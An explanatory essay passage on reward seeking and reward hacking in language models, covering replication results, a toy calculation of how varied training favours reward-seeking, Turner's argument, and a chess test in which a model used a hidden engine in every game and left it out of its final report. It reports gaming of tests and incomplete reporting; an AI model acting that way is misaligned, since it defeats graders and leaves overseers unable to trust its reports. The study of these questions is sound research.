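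The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failure to replicate on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model without making it noticeably more attentive to its grader.

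A difference in how varied the training was might explain this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

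A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model begins with a habit suited to each environment, and reward-seeking is a million times less common than any of these habits. Training runs for 200 rounds, divided equally among the environments. Each round multiplies the weight of every strategy that earns reward in that round by 1.1. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so it grows in all 200 rounds, while each habit grows only in the rounds spent in its own environment.

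| Number of environments | Reward-seeking compared with a habit after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 73 |
| 4 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 28 to 1 |

The same argument favours other general strategies, including the one developers want, which is doing what the user asked. That strategy works in every environment where the grader is right, so reward-seeking gains on it only when the grader rewards something else. If this happens in 5% of rounds, the relative advantage of reward-seeking grows by a factor of about 2.6 over 200 rounds and nearly 14,000 over 2,000. A developer who trains for a long time on varied tasks therefore has more reason to fix rare grader errors.

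### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a well-trained agent need not want reward. In the usual algorithms, reward determines how much training strengthens the computations that led to an action. This process doesn't require the agent to represent reward or care about it. A robot rewarded for tidying may come to care about tidy rooms. If it never earned reward in training by pressing the button that delivers reward, it has no particular reason to start pressing that button later.

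Højmark and colleagues mention an example that fits Turner's view. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The reward function was correct, but the agent learned to seek neither the reward nor the coin. Even when a designer has fixed every fault in a reward, an agent can still learn the wrong goal if something else always accompanied success in training.

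The o3 experiments contradict this account less directly than they might seem to. Language models learn about AI training from text before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their reasoning during it is about what the grader will probably reward. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, training strengthens it, just as it strengthened running to the right. Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that every agent trained with rewards seeks them, but it can't rule out reward-seeking in a model that has already learned what a grader is.

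The final goals of reward-seeking models are also unclear. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by behaviour, so the term covers both a model whose final goal is the grader's approval and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. The difference matters most to developers after training, when nothing is grading the model any more.

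### Whose mistake a hack is

Some people object to the term "reward hacking" because it seems to imply that the agent is at fault for the designer's error. The boat did exactly what its score encouraged, and OpenAI described the case as a misspecified reward function. The objection is fair for agents like this, which don't know what a race is and so can't cheat at one.

Language models are harder to judge because they can often tell what the user meant. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong opponent. The instructions said the test measured "your ability" to play, but the computer also had a chess engine, a program far stronger than any human player. The model used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

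Hoang thought the model might reasonably count its tools as part of its ability, since OpenAI had trained it to use them. Changing "ability" to "own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game out of ten. The model won that game and lost the other nine. This doesn't show what the model believed in the original experiment, but it weakens the claim that the model knowingly broke a rule. Hoang argues that a test for cheating should distinguish a plausible reading of a vague instruction from a violation of a clear one.

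This distinction helps a designer decide what to change. If clearer wording stops the behaviour, the instructions were at least part of the problem. Clearer wording is not enough if the behaviour continues after an explicit ban, as it did for a few models in the tests with planted solutions.

Brendan Long replied to Hoang that a system that needs such precise wording is dangerous even if each failure has an innocent explanation. Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions and could see which ones worked because the test recorded every use of the engine. But someone giving a model real work has to choose the wording before knowing which loophole it will find.
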